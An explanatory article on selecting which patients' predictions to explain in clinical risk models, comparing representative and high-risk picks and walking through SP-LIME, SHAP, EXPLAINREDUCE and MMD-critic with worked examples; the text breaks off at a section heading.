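# Choosing Which Patients to Explain in a Clinical Prediction Model: Representative or High-Risk Cases

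## Risk models, explanations of single patients, and the choice of whom to show

A clinical prediction model uses a patient's data, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, to estimate the probability of an outcome such as death or sepsis (organ failure brought on by infection). Some hospitals run models that score every patient several times an hour. Explanation methods can break down any one prediction into the factors behind it, but each breakdown takes time to read, so a clinician who wants to understand a model can study only a handful out of thousands. The choice of patients matters a good deal, because a clinician could form a different idea of what the model does from ten ordinary patients than from ten very sick ones.

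### Predictions and thresholds

Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, give the example of a model that estimates someone's five-year risk of death at 0.3. That number describes a group. Of 100 people with the same characteristics, the model predicts that 30 will die within five years, but it can't predict which 30.

Predicted risk, the probability the model gives, is also only an estimate and may not be close to the patient's true risk. Riley and colleagues built one model of death after a heart attack on 40,830 patients and a second on 500 of them. The second model gave one patient a predicted risk of 0.24, with a 95% uncertainty interval from about 0.08 (fairly low) to 0.58 (very high). Most models give the single figure without an interval. Models with similar overall performance can give the same patient contradictory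 risks, according to earlier studies cited in *Identify the underlying true model from other models for clinical practice*.

To act on a probability, someone has to set a threshold above which to treat, test or send an alert. Near that threshold, small differences in the probability can change the decision. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his cancer risk were 0.05 or more. The model's equation gives him a risk of 0.051, but averaging over the model's uncertainty gives 0.047, so he would not choose the biopsy.

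Once the outcome is known, a threshold sorts patients into four groups. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial model inside the electronic medical record, on 31,951 hospitalizations in the Boston area. The model produces a score from 0 to 100. Higher scores mean higher risk, but the score is not a probability. They used an alert threshold of 25, and no clinician saw the scores. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 hospitalizations. The model flagged 62% of those in advance and did not flag 87.6% of the others. The numbers in the table are calculated from these rates.

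| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached 25 | 650 correct flags | about 3,830 false alarms |
| Score stayed below 25 before onset | 399 missed patients | about 27,070 correct non-flags |

Roughly six out of seven flagged patients never developed sepsis. These counts make the model look better than hourly counts do, because they treat each hospitalization as one prediction. When Tuttle and colleagues assessed predictions hour by hour, there were 24 false alerts for every true one. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that the measured performance of another sepsis model varied substantially with the definition applied, so whether a patient counts as missed depends partly on how sepsis is defined.

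The threshold for flagging a patient also varies between health systems. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied the same product at four US health systems, each of which had tuned it on its own records. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the four systems needed thresholds of 14, 29, 35 and 37. At those thresholds, a patient with a score of 30 would be flagged at only two of the four.

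### Explaining one prediction

A local explanation is an account of why the model made its prediction for a single patient. It usually assigns each feature a number, called an attribution, that is positive if the feature raised the prediction and negative if it lowered it.

Fan, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable machine learning enables early identification of financial risk and resource optimization*, show an explanation for one patient in Beijing who had surgery for colorectal cancer. Their model predicts the probability that the hospital stay will cost more than a fixed reimbursement benchmark. The explanation starts from the model's average prediction, about 0.388. Complications after the operation, a laparoscopy-assisted technique and a long stay each raise the estimate, which ends at 0.96. The attributions add up to the difference of about 0.57.

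Attributions divide a model's prediction among its inputs, but they do not identify the causes of the outcome. *Development and Validation of a Mixture-of-Experts–Based Model for Postoperative In-Hospital Mortality Risk* gives the example of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. It may get a large attribution in a model of death after surgery because doctors give it to unstable patients, so a large attribution is not a reason to withdraw the drug.

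*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), one of two methods that come up repeatedly. The software makes many altered copies of a patient's record with some features switched off and runs each copy through the original model. It then fits a short linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the real record. The formula's coefficients are the attributions. In the paper's example, the model predicts flu; sneezing and headache count towards the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. The formula only has to hold for records similar to that patient's. A feature that matters there may matter little to the model overall, and the reverse, so one LIME explanation is weak evidence about the model as a whole. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) also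 cautions that some clinicians find LIME explanations confusing where developers think them straightforward.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), introduced by Lundberg and Lee (2017) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, guarantees that the baseline plus the attributions exactly equals the prediction. It starts with no features known and reveals them one at a time, recording how far the expected prediction moves at each step. Since the order can change the result, SHAP averages over all orders. For example, suppose an invented patient has a baseline of 0.10 and two features, lactate and age. Lactate alone would move the prediction to 0.20, age alone to 0.15, and both together to 0.40. If lactate comes first, it gets 0.10 and age gets 0.20; if age comes first, it gets 0.05 and lactate gets 0.25. The averages are 0.175 for lactate and 0.125 for age, which sum to 0.30,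 the difference between the prediction and the baseline. Lundberg and Lee prove that, within the family of additive explanations, only this solution satisfies three reasonable conditions. LIME belongs to the same family, but its usual settings violate at least one of them. Exact SHAP values take a lot of computation, so software usually approximates them, often by assuming that the features are independent.

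Because attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, they must sum to a positive number whenever the prediction is above the baseline. A viewer who sees only high-risk patients therefore sees only explanations in which the upward contributions outweigh the downward ones. In a linear model with independent features, each attribution is the feature's weight times the patient's difference from the average for that feature. A patient who is average on every feature gets attributions of zero, so the most typical patients may have the least informative explanations.

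### Whom to explain, and whom to show as the explanation

The University of Michigan's share of Wong and colleagues' data came to 32,642 encounters in four months, or about 270 a day, with a median of 93 scores for each. Nobody can read that many explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues call the number of explanations a person is willing to look at the budget, B, and choosing B cases the "pick step". Opening the first few rows of a spreadsheet is one way to choose, though not a very good one. Ribeiro and colleagues' own method, the submodular pick, selects patients whose explanations together cover the features the model relies on. Hospital alert systems explain the patients who cross the threshold, which is also a selection rule.

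Choosing which patients to explain is easily confused with choosing which past patients to show in an explanation. Some methods explain a prediction by displaying past patients who resemble the current one, instead of attributions or alongside them. Suppose a model gives Mrs A a high risk of sepsis, and the screen shows three earlier patients like her. A good rule for choosing those three patients doesn't help decide whether explaining Mrs A's prediction is worth the clinician's time.

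Two interview studies differ on how useful health professionals find these displays of past patients. Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed ten intensive care and emergency clinicians at a Toronto children's hospital. The clinicians saw some use for similar patients in diagnosis, but found them unappealing under time pressure. They also said that patients can reach the same outcome by very different routes, which makes "similar" hard to define. Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024), in *Improving Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI and XAI*, interviewed 12 health professionals and 4 students about a system that assesses stroke patients' movements. Participants ranked example-based explanations as the most useful kind for getting to know the system. But some thought stroke survivors too different from one another for examples to help much, and one asked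 whether the colour of a patient's clothes would affect which cases came up as similar. The difference in setting probably explains much of the disagreement, since a therapist reviewing an exercise has more time than a doctor answering a cardiac arrest alarm. Both studies recorded stated preferences and did not measure what participants learned from the examples.

### Meanings of "representative" and "high-risk"

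Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, find no single meaning for "representative". The word took on its political sense of standing for others in the seventeenth century, and statisticians have argued over it since at least the late nineteenth. It can mean typical, having the same proportions as the whole, or something closer to coverage. With prediction models, a patient can also be typical in different ways. The patient's data may be typical, such as an ordinary age and ordinary laboratory results. The reasons for the prediction may be typical, meaning that the attributions look like those of many other patients. Or the prediction itself may be typical.

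A model can give two patients nearly the same prediction for different reasons. Fan and colleagues tried their model on 12 new patients, and two of them received predictions of 76% and 75%. The main factors were age, smoking and lung disease for one, and poorly controlled diabetes for the other. Chasalow and Levy retell an old teaching example in which the average length of people's right arms is estimated by picking people whose left arms are of average length. This works because the lengths of a person's two arms are so closely correlated, but statisticians ran into trouble when they tried the method on real problems with weaker correlations. Choosing patients with typical data in the hope of seeing typical reasons also depends on a close correlation between the two.

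A representative sample contains few cases when the outcome is rare. In a proportional sample of 100 of Tuttle and colleagues' hospitalizations, about 85 would be correctly left unflagged, 12 would be false alarms, 2 would be correctly flagged and 1 would be a missed case. If only ten are drawn at random, there is roughly a 70% chance that none involves sepsis. The typical prediction is also unremarkable, since the median hospitalization peaked at a score of 3.

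"High-risk" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to predicted risk or to true risk, which nobody can observe for a single person. Here it means predicted risk unless stated otherwise. The gap between the two can be large even for whole groups. In a validation of a breast cancer model shown by Riley and colleagues, people with a predicted recurrence risk of 0.2 had an actual risk between about 0.25 and 0.45. A rule that picks the highest predictions would pass over these people, whatever their true risk. A patient's outcome doesn't reveal their true risk either. Someone with a true risk of 0.3 has a 70% chance of not having the event, so a prediction that turned out to be a false alarm may still have been sensible.

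Fan and colleagues call their patient with a prediction of 0.96 a "representative high-risk patient". That might mean the patient is typical of those with high scores, but the prediction isn't typical of the whole group, whose average is 0.388.

### Three reasons to look at explanations

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it. Explanations can inform both judgments, and a third purpose is to help clinicians learn to work with a model once they have it.

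Judging a model before use is largely a search for faults. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the outcome. A model that exploited this could have very high accuracy and still be useless on new patients. An explanation would reveal the problem by listing the ID number among the reasons for a prediction. To find such faults, the patients shown should together reveal as many as possible of the patterns the model relies on, including odd ones. It matters little whether those patients are typical or high-risk.

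Learning to work with a model means forming a mental model of it, a set of beliefs about how it works and when it goes wrong. In *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) report interviews with 21 pathologists who were trying out an assistant for diagnosing prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know much more than the reasons behind individual cases, including the assistant's known strengths and limitations, and they likened this to what they know of a colleague whose second opinion they seek. Lee and colleagues' participants wanted to know how their system coped with common symptoms, difficult tasks and borderline cases. They had reason to ask, since even after the introductory material only 3 of the 16 correctly guessed all three of the outputs they were asked to predict.

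To decide what to do for a current patient, the clinicians in Tonekaboni and colleagues' study wanted to see which features drove that patient's score, especially when the score disagreed with their own judgement. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* makes the same case with the example of a bare "78%" risk of low blood pressure under anaesthesia, from which the anaesthetist can't tell what is behind the figure or what to change. The article adds that prospective studies still need to test whether acting on such explanations improves outcomes.

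The best selection of patients probably differs between getting to know a model and making decisions with it, though the interviews support that only indirectly. Half of Lee and colleagues' participants ranked the types of explanation differently for these two purposes, but the study did not vary which patients they saw. The available information also differs. Before a model goes live, its evaluators can use old records with known outcomes to find and study the patients it missed and its false alarms. Clinicians using the model on the ward cannot select cases this way because they do not yet know their patients' outcomes.

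## SP-LIME: choosing patients whose explanations cover the model's features

SP-LIME, the submodular pick method of Ribeiro and colleagues, suits an evaluator who has plenty of old records but time to read only a few explanations. The software explains every record with LIME, then chooses a small set of patients whose explanations together mention the features that matter most across the dataset. These patients are representative of the features behind the model's predictions, but their ages and laboratory results may be quite unusual, because the selection doesn't depend on how densely patients cluster in the data.

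### The algorithm

The software first puts all the explanations into a table, W, with a row for each patient and a column for each feature. The entry W(i, j) is the absolute value of feature j's attribution in patient i's explanation. Most entries are zero because each LIME explanation includes only a few features, up to a maximum the user sets.

Each feature then gets an importance, which is the square root of its column total:

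I(j) = √( W(1, j) + W(2, j) + … + W(n, j) )

A feature can have a high importance because of large attributions in a few patients or modest ones in many. Ribeiro and colleagues give no reason for the square root, but it narrows the gap between common and rare features. A feature whose column sums to 100 counts ten times as much as one whose column sums to 1, rather than a hundred times.

The coverage of a set of patients, V, is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of their explanations:

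c(V) = the sum of I(j) over every feature j with W(i, j) > 0 for some patient i in V

A feature counts once, however many of the chosen patients' explanations include it. The goal is to find the set of B patients with the highest coverage, where B is the budget. Checking every set is impractical, because there are more than 10²³ ways to choose 10 patients from 1,000. The problem is also NP-hard, so no known fast method always finds the best set. SP-LIME therefore builds the set greedily. It starts with the patient who has the highest coverage, then repeatedly adds the patient who increases coverage the most, until the set has B patients.

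A greedy choice can miss the best set, for example if the first patient overlaps with two others who would have made a better pair. But the result can't be too far from the best, because coverage has diminishing returns, a property called submodularity. Adding a patient to a larger set never gains more coverage than adding the same patient to a smaller set inside it, since the larger set may already cover some of that patient's features.

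For the proof, let OPT be the best possible coverage and c the coverage of the greedy set so far. Adding all B patients from the best set to the greedy set would close the gap OPT − c. By diminishing returns, the separate gains from those B patients add up to at least this gap, so at least one of them would close at least 1/B of it. The greedy step picks the patient with the largest gain, so it also closes at least 1/B of the gap. After B steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/B)^B × OPT.

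*EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025), which describes a successor to SP-LIME, gives the guarantee for each budget. With two patients, the greedy set reaches at least 75% of the best coverage that any two patients can achieve. The guarantee is 67% for five patients and 65% for ten, and it keeps falling as the budget grows, but never below 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. The best achievable coverage may itself be low if the model uses many features. The guarantees are worst cases, and in the paper's experiments the greedy results came close to the optimum.

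### An example with six patients

The table shows the sizes of six invented patients' attributions. All raise the predicted risk except the one for F's asthma, which lowers it. The last two columns give each patient's coverage alone and the coverage they would add once A is in the set.

| Patient | Predicted risk | Attributions | Coverage alone | Added after A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | lactate 0.5, blood pressure 0.4 | 2.24 | – |
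| B | 0.88 | lactate 0.4, blood pressure 0.5 | 2.24 | 0 |
| C | 0.81 | lactate 0.4, blood pressure 0.3 | 2.24 | 0 |
| D | 0.30 | age 0.3, creatinine 0.2 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| E | 0.12 | age 0.2, temperature 0.1 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| F | 0.08 | asthma 0.3 (lowers risk), age 0.2 | 1.38 | 1.38 |

Lactate's column adds up to 1.3, so its importance is √1.3, or 1.140. The other importances are 1.095 for blood pressure, 0.837 for age, 0.548 for asthma, 0.447 for creatinine and 0.316 for temperature. The six importances add up to 4.383.

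With a budget of two, A, B and C tie for the first choice because they have the same two features. Taking A, the first on the list, leaves B and C with nothing to add, and F then adds the most. A and F have a coverage of 3.620, about 83% of the total. No pair has higher coverage, though B and F or C and F would equal it.

Patients A and B have the highest predicted risks, and together their explanations have 51% coverage. The two explanations are nearly the same, so someone who viewed only these would learn that the model relies on lactate and blood pressure in very sick patients, but nothing about how it predicts risk for anyone else. F's explanation is probably the most useful of the six to an evaluator, since most doctors would want to know why asthma makes a patient look safer, as it did in a real model of pneumonia deaths. But F has the lowest predicted risk, so someone viewing patients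 from highest to lowest risk would reach F last.

### Adding predicted risk to the score

An evaluator might reasonably want both kinds of patient, since the model's errors matter most where the patients are sickest. One simple compromise adds the predicted risks to the score:

score(V) = c(V) + λ × (the sum of the predicted risks in V)

The nonnegative number λ sets how much risk counts. When λ is zero, this is SP-LIME, and when λ is very large, it amounts to picking the patients with the highest predicted risks. *An Embarrassingly Simple Data Selection Strategy for Million-Scale Multi-Modal Instruction-Tuning* (2025), a paper on choosing training data, points out that ranking items by any single score and taking the top few solves the problem exactly, but that such a score doesn't penalize redundancy. B would count for 0.88 whether or not A was already in the set.

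The greedy guarantee still holds when predicted risk is added to the coverage score. A patient's gain in the combined score is the coverage they add, which never increases as the set grows, plus λ times their predicted risk, which stays the same. Their gain therefore never increases, so the combined score also has diminishing returns and the proof applies unchanged. Seppäläinen and colleagues use the same property to combine two other scores.

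In the example, any λ above zero breaks the tie in favour of A. For second place, F then adds 1.384 + 0.08λ, D adds 1.284 + 0.30λ, and B adds 0.88λ. D overtakes F when λ exceeds about 0.46, and B overtakes D when λ exceeds about 2.21.

| λ | Chosen pair | Coverage | Asthma effect shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.46 | A and F | 83% | Yes |
| About 0.46 to 2.21 | A and D | 80% | No |
| Above about 2.21 | A and B | 51% | No |

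The middle row is worrying because choosing a somewhat sicker patient removes the one explanation that might have stopped the model from going live, yet lowers coverage by only two or three percentage points. The guarantee doesn't prevent this because it applies to the combined score. In the bottom row, the pair has only 62% of the best possible coverage, below the 75% that plain SP-LIME guarantees for two patients.

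The effect of a given λ is also hard to predict. If the dataset held 100 copies of each patient, every importance would be ten times larger but the predicted risks would be the same, so D would not overtake F until λ reached about 4.6. Dividing coverage by its total removes this dependence on dataset size. The two switches in the example then occur at about 0.10 and 0.50, but the choice between those values is still a matter of judgement.

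*Submodular Evaluation Subset Selection in Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2026), which chooses test questions for language models, combines two aims differently. It gives hard examples more weight in the coverage score itself and proves that the score still has diminishing returns. The equivalent for patients would be to multiply each row of W by the patient's predicted risk before adding up the columns. In the example, this also chooses A and D. Asthma's importance falls to 0.15 because the only patient with that attribution has a predicted risk of 0.08. Any effect that lowers predicted risk will tend to lose importance in the same way, because the patients who show it most clearly often have low predicted risk.

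Splitting the budget would avoid the problem here. If one place goes to the patient with the highest predicted risk and the other to the patient who then adds the most coverage, the selection is A and F, and there is no λ to set.

### Weaknesses of the coverage score

F is in the pair only because the example is so small. If there were 1,000 patients like each of A to E and 10 like F, lactate's importance would be 36.1 and asthma's 1.7. The greedy algorithm would pick A, D, E and then F, so a viewer with a budget of three would never see the asthma effect. F loses second place to D as soon as patients like F are less than two-thirds as common as patients like D. SP-LIME is therefore a poor way to find faults that show up in only a few patients, even though the square root narrows the gap in importance between common and rare patterns.

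*NormLime* (2019) proposes a measure of importance that would treat rare features better. It averages a feature's attributions over only the explanations that use the feature, so patients without asthma don't lower asthma's score. In the six-patient example, a simple average of this kind gives asthma 0.30 and age 0.23, whereas SP-LIME's formula scores age much higher than asthma. But a feature with a large attribution in a single patient, perhaps by chance, could rank first.

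Accounts of SP-LIME's formula also differ. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, leaves out the square root, while *NormLime* squares the attributions before adding them. All three versions choose A and F from the six patients, but they give coverage of 83%, 92% and 88% for the pair, so a coverage percentage is hard to interpret without its formula.

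Another weakness is that any attribution above zero counts in full. F's modest attribution for age is credited with all of age's importance, and so would an attribution of 0.001 be. This works tolerably with LIME because its explanations are short. With SHAP, every feature may get at least a tiny attribution, and then the first patient covers everything and the remaining choices are arbitrary. Anyone who uses the pick with SHAP values therefore needs to set the small ones to zero first, and the cut-off will affect which patients are chosen.

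The score also ignores the sign of each attribution. Low blood pressure might raise one patient's predicted risk and normal blood pressure might lower another's, but once the first patient is in the set, the second adds no credit for blood pressure. If asthma raised the predicted risk of some patients and lowered that of others, SP-LIME could show only one of these effects. Giving each feature two columns, one for raising risk and one for lowering it, would fix this and keep the guarantee.

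Missed interactions are harder to fix. In the earlier SHAP example, lactate and age together moved a prediction much further than their separate effects combined. A patient with both features covers both columns, so a similar patient with high lactate and no age effect adds no coverage and is left out. But a viewer would discover the interaction by comparing those two patients.

SP-LIME also doesn't use patients' outcomes, so F gets the same score whether F died or went home well. A death would mean the model missed F, perhaps making this the most important record in the file, whereas the prediction may have been fine if F went home well. A false alarm likewise gets the same score as a correct flag. Evaluators who have the outcomes could run the pick separately on missed patients and false alarms, which would at least guarantee some of each.

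Finally, SP-LIME does not show how many other patients each chosen patient represents. The number of patients with a feature affects that feature's importance, but the viewer sees only A and F and could easily assume that each represents half of the patients. In the enlarged dataset, 3,000 patients share A's two features and 10 share F's.

Running the pick also takes time because it requires a LIME explanation for every record, as Madsen and colleagues note. Ribeiro and colleagues report that explaining one prediction of a large random forest took under three seconds on a laptop. At three seconds each, explaining all 32,642 Michigan encounters would take about 27 hours. That is acceptable for a one-off evaluation, but not for a ward that needs a new selection every morning.

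### Tests with simulated users and crowdworkers

Ribeiro and colleagues tested SP-LIME on text classifiers, with simulated users and then with people recruited online. No clinicians took part, and none of the classifiers used patient data.

The simulation used reviews of books and DVDs, which the models classified as positive or negative. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial features that were misleading by design. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews of one class and 20% of the other, so a model could use it to predict the class. In the test data, each appeared in 10% of both classes, so it no longer helped. They then trained pairs of random forests until they had two whose validation accuracies were within 0.1% of each other but whose test accuracies differed by at least 5%, so validation accuracy couldn't show which was better.

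The simulated user looked at B explanations from each model and marked as untrustworthy every artificial feature that appeared in them. It then counted how many of each model's predictions depended on the marked features and chose the model with fewer. Across 800 runs, the user chose the better model more often with LIME and submodular picks than with any other combination. The advantage over random picks was largest when the user saw only a few explanations.

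That result is roughly what one would expect from the design. The simulated user recognizes a bad feature on sight and never forgets it, so the best selection is more or less the one that displays the most features. The fake features were also common, and coverage works best when features are common. The simulation shows that greedy coverage finds such features faster than chance, but a real user also has to notice them.

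For their test with people, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The model scored 94.0% on held-out posts, but largely by relying on words unrelated to either subject, such as "Posting", which comes from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On a new set of web pages about the two subjects, the model's accuracy fell to 57.3%. A second version, trained after many such words were removed, scored lower on the held-out posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so choosing by held-out accuracy would have meant picking the model that did worse on new data.

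Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who had a basic knowledge of religion and no expertise in machine learning, saw explanations from the two models side by side. Each person saw six documents, with six highlighted words per explanation, and then said which model would do better in the real world. Each condition had 100 people. For LIME, Madsen and colleagues report 89% correct with submodular picks and 75% with random picks, compared with 50% for guessing.

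This is the best direct evidence for SP-LIME. With 100 people per group, the 14-point difference has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the advantage is probably real but could be small. Random picks also did fairly well, presumably because the misleading words were so frequent that six random documents usually contained some. The experiment did not test showing people the most confident predictions, which would have been the closest equivalent to showing high-risk patients.

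In another experiment, crowdworkers tried to improve the worse model by marking words for deletion. Each person saw ten explanations, each containing ten words. Ten people did the first round, which produced ten retrained models. Five new people then worked on each of those models, and five more on each of the resulting models, which produced 250 final models. The models improved more on the web pages when the documents were chosen by submodular pick than when they were picked at random. Crowdworkers also deleted more words over the three rounds with submodular pick, an average of 200 compared with 157. Each round took 3.6 minutes on average.

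These tasks may make the method look more useful than it would be in clinical work. Anyone can tell that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism. A clinician would object just as quickly to a patient's ID number, but many misleading clinical features look plausible. A large attribution to vasopressor use could reflect severe illness or one hospital's habits, and a clinician can't tell which from a single explanation.

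### Huskies, wolves and a deliberately bad model

The paper's best-known experiment is about explanations and has very little to do with how to choose them. To see whether people would notice a model relying on the background, Ribeiro and colleagues trained one to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, using 20 images hand-picked so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further images, the model predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

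The participants were 27 graduate students who had all taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten images with the model's predictions but no explanations. The model labeled eight correctly, but it labeled a wolf without snow as a husky and a husky in snow as a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the model and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same images with the parts that had driven each prediction highlighted, and answered the same questions.

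Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The explanations seem to have helped a good deal, but no comparison group looked at the images twice without explanations, and the questions may have made some students more suspicious.

All the students saw the same ten images, so the experiment can't show whether one selection is better than another. Ribeiro and colleagues had no version of the submodular pick for images, since "lactate" means the same thing for every patient but a patch in one photograph doesn't correspond to the same patch in another. Their hand-made selection probably mattered, because only the two mistakes could show whether the model relied on the animal or the background, and 12 students had suspected the snow before they saw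 any explanation. Ten random images might have included none that could show this.

Looking at a model's mistakes may not be enough to reveal problems in its data. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people looked at many of a classifier's errors on the newsgroup posts, without explanations, and didn't notice the serious problems in the data.

### A comparison with random selection

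Ahuja, Zame and van der Schaar (2018), in *Optimal Piecewise Local-Linear Approximations*, compared SP-LIME with random selection and their own method, using a random forest that predicted Boston house prices from a dataset of 506 records. Each method chose four records. Ahuja and colleagues measured how spread out the four were by the average distance from each record to its nearest neighbour among the other three. They did this for the attributions, the predictions and the raw features, and averaged the results for random selection over ten draws.

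| Selection | Spread of attributions | Spread of predictions | Spread of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.60 | 3.87 | 3.75 |
| SP-LIME | 0.63 | 4.38 | 3.20 |
| Ahuja and colleagues' method | 0.68 | 8.69 | 3.80 |

SP-LIME beat random selection by 5% on the diversity of attributions, which it is supposed to diversify, but did 15% worse on the diversity of patients' feature values. The comparison isn't quite fair, because SP-LIME maximizes the number and importance of the features covered, and two explanations can cover different features without being far apart by this measure. The test also used only one small dataset and no human participants. Still, four patients chosen by SP-LIME may be rather alike in their data, and random selection could have produced a more varied group.

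The rival method divides the records into groups and explains the record at the centre of each. In this test, the groups were four ranges of predicted price, which accounts for most of its large lead on the spread of predictions. The clinical equivalent would take one patient from each of four bands of predicted risk, so the viewer would see both high-risk and low-risk patients, which SP-LIME doesn't guarantee. The test suggests that choosing patients this way may be worthwhile, since the local crime rate was among the most important features for the most expensive houses but was not in the top five for any other group.

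### Later versions

EXPLAINREDUCE, the method of Seppäläinen and colleagues, defines coverage differently, as the share of records that at least one chosen explanation fits. A LIME explanation is a small formula, and a formula fitted to one patient can also produce predictions for others. The software applies each formula to every record and checks whether the result is within a set tolerance of the original model's prediction. It then chooses, again greedily, a few formulas that together fit as many records as possible. A second version minimizes the average error instead, and a third gives equal weight to both aims.

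This method addresses two of SP-LIME's weaknesses by keeping the plus and minus signs in the formulas and letting the viewer learn how many patients each formula represents. Across twelve datasets, about five formulas usually reproduced the model's predictions nearly as well as a full set of 500, and sometimes better. The software only had to explain a random sample of the records. On the Adult dataset, which has 48,842 records, the method matched or beat SP-LIME on both accuracy and the share of records it fitted.

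EXPLAINREDUCE can also miss rare patterns. In the enlarged example, the 10 patients like F are 0.2% of the total, so a formula that fits only them would add 0.2 percentage points of coverage. A small set of formulas could fit nearly every patient without showing the asthma effect. The evidence for EXPLAINREDUCE is all computational. None of the datasets held patient records, and Seppäläinen and colleagues did not test whether reading the five formulas helped people understand a model better.

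*L2GTX* (Mekonnen, Longo and colleagues, 2026) adapts SP-LIME to signals that change over time, such as heart tracings. A tracing has no ready-made features, so the software describes it by its rises, falls, peaks and troughs, and estimates how much each contributed to the prediction. It merges similar events from different tracings and uses the merged events in place of features in SP-LIME's table. The square-root importance and greedy selection are unchanged. The software then summarizes the events in the chosen tracings, for example as a typical peak at a certain time and height.

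One of Mekonnen and colleagues' six datasets contains 200 recorded heartbeats, some normal and some from patients with a heart attack. In the summaries, the normal heartbeats had many moderately important events, while a few pronounced swings dominated those from heart attacks. The researchers consider this consistent with how cardiologists describe the tracings, but they left expert evaluation to future work.

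Their measurements don't test the selection either. They measured how well the local explanations of the chosen heartbeats fit the model, and found R² values (the share of variation explained) of about 0.78 to 0.83. A set of heartbeats could score highly on this measure and still leave out important kinds of heartbeat. They also didn't compare the selection with random picks. The software drew 15 heartbeats from each of the two classes and kept half of the 30, whereas a clinician with time for three would need a much stricter choice.

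### Use on clinical data

Published uses of SP-LIME on health data tend to use its feature ranking but make little use of the patients it picks. *Exploring Hybrid and Ensemble Models for Multiclass Prediction of Mental Health Status* (2022) used the importance formula to rank eight groups of language features in models that predict six mental health conditions from social media posts. This is a reasonable use of the formula, but it leaves out the next step of examining individual cases.

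Parvin, Nimmy and Kamal (2024), in *Convolutional neural network based data interpretable framework for Alzheimer’s treatment planning*, applied SP-LIME to tabular medical records from a public dataset of 416 people aged 18 to 96, as part of a larger system that also analysed brain scans and gene activity. They report that the most significant factors were age, brain volume and "clinical dementia" for patients with dementia, and sex, mental state and the volume inside the skull for those without.

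If "clinical dementia" is a doctor's rating of how severe the dementia is, the model has been given something close to the answer. An evaluator would want to catch this sort of leak, but Parvin and colleagues present the factor as a finding about the disease. Their description of the method also mentions "HR data" and "job satisfaction", apparently left over from another project, which makes it harder to tell what they ran. They built a dashboard to show doctors the explanations, but report no test in which a doctor used it.

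## Prototypes and criticisms: choosing typical patients and exceptions

Unlike SP-LIME, MMD-critic chooses patients by how they cluster in the data. It needs no model, only a measure of how similar any two patients are. It produces two short lists of real patients: prototypes, who are typical of the dataset, and criticisms, whom the prototypes represent badly. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) introduced the method in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* because they thought prototypes alone rarely convey what a complex dataset is like. In their slides on the work, Kim and colleagues add that people tend to over-generalize from examples, which is a risk for anyone who sees only typical cases.

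### Comparing a few patients with the whole dataset

The similarity measure, or kernel, usually equals 1 for two patients with identical data and falls towards 0 as their data differ more. Kim and colleagues used exp(−γ × squared distance), where γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) used the same standard kernel with MMD-critic to find typical images of a class.

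The method then needs a number for how badly a selection represents the dataset. That number is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which in its squared form combines three averages:

MMD² = (average similarity between two patients in the dataset) − 2 × (average similarity between a patient and a prototype) + (average similarity between two prototypes)

The averages include each patient paired with themselves. The first average doesn't depend on which prototypes are selected. The second lowers the discrepancy when the prototypes resemble many patients, and the third raises it when the prototypes resemble each other, which discourages near-duplicates. The software picks prototypes greedily, at each step adding the patient who gives the lowest discrepancy.

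To find the criticisms, it calculates a witness function for every patient x:

f(x) = (average similarity of x to all patients) − (average similarity of x to the prototypes)

The value of f(x) is positive when patients like x are more common in the dataset than among the prototypes, and negative when they are less common. The criticisms are the patients for whom the absolute value of f is large. The score also includes the logarithm of the determinant of the matrix of similarities between the criticisms, which rewards variety so that they don't all come from the same small group.

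Greedy selection of prototypes has the same 63% guarantee as SP-LIME, but only if the score has diminishing returns and never falls as the set grows. Jitkrittum's (2017) reading-group slides, *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, give conditions that ensure both properties. One is that the similarity between any two different patients is at most 1/(n³ + 2n² − 2n − 3), where n is the number of patients. That is about 1 in 8,800 for 20 patients and 1 in a billion for 1,000. A large enough γ always meets this condition, but it also makes all patients so dissimilar that one selection is about as good as another. The conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary. Still, with any useful kernel, greedy selection is probably a sensible heuristic without a guarantee.

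### Twenty patients in three groups

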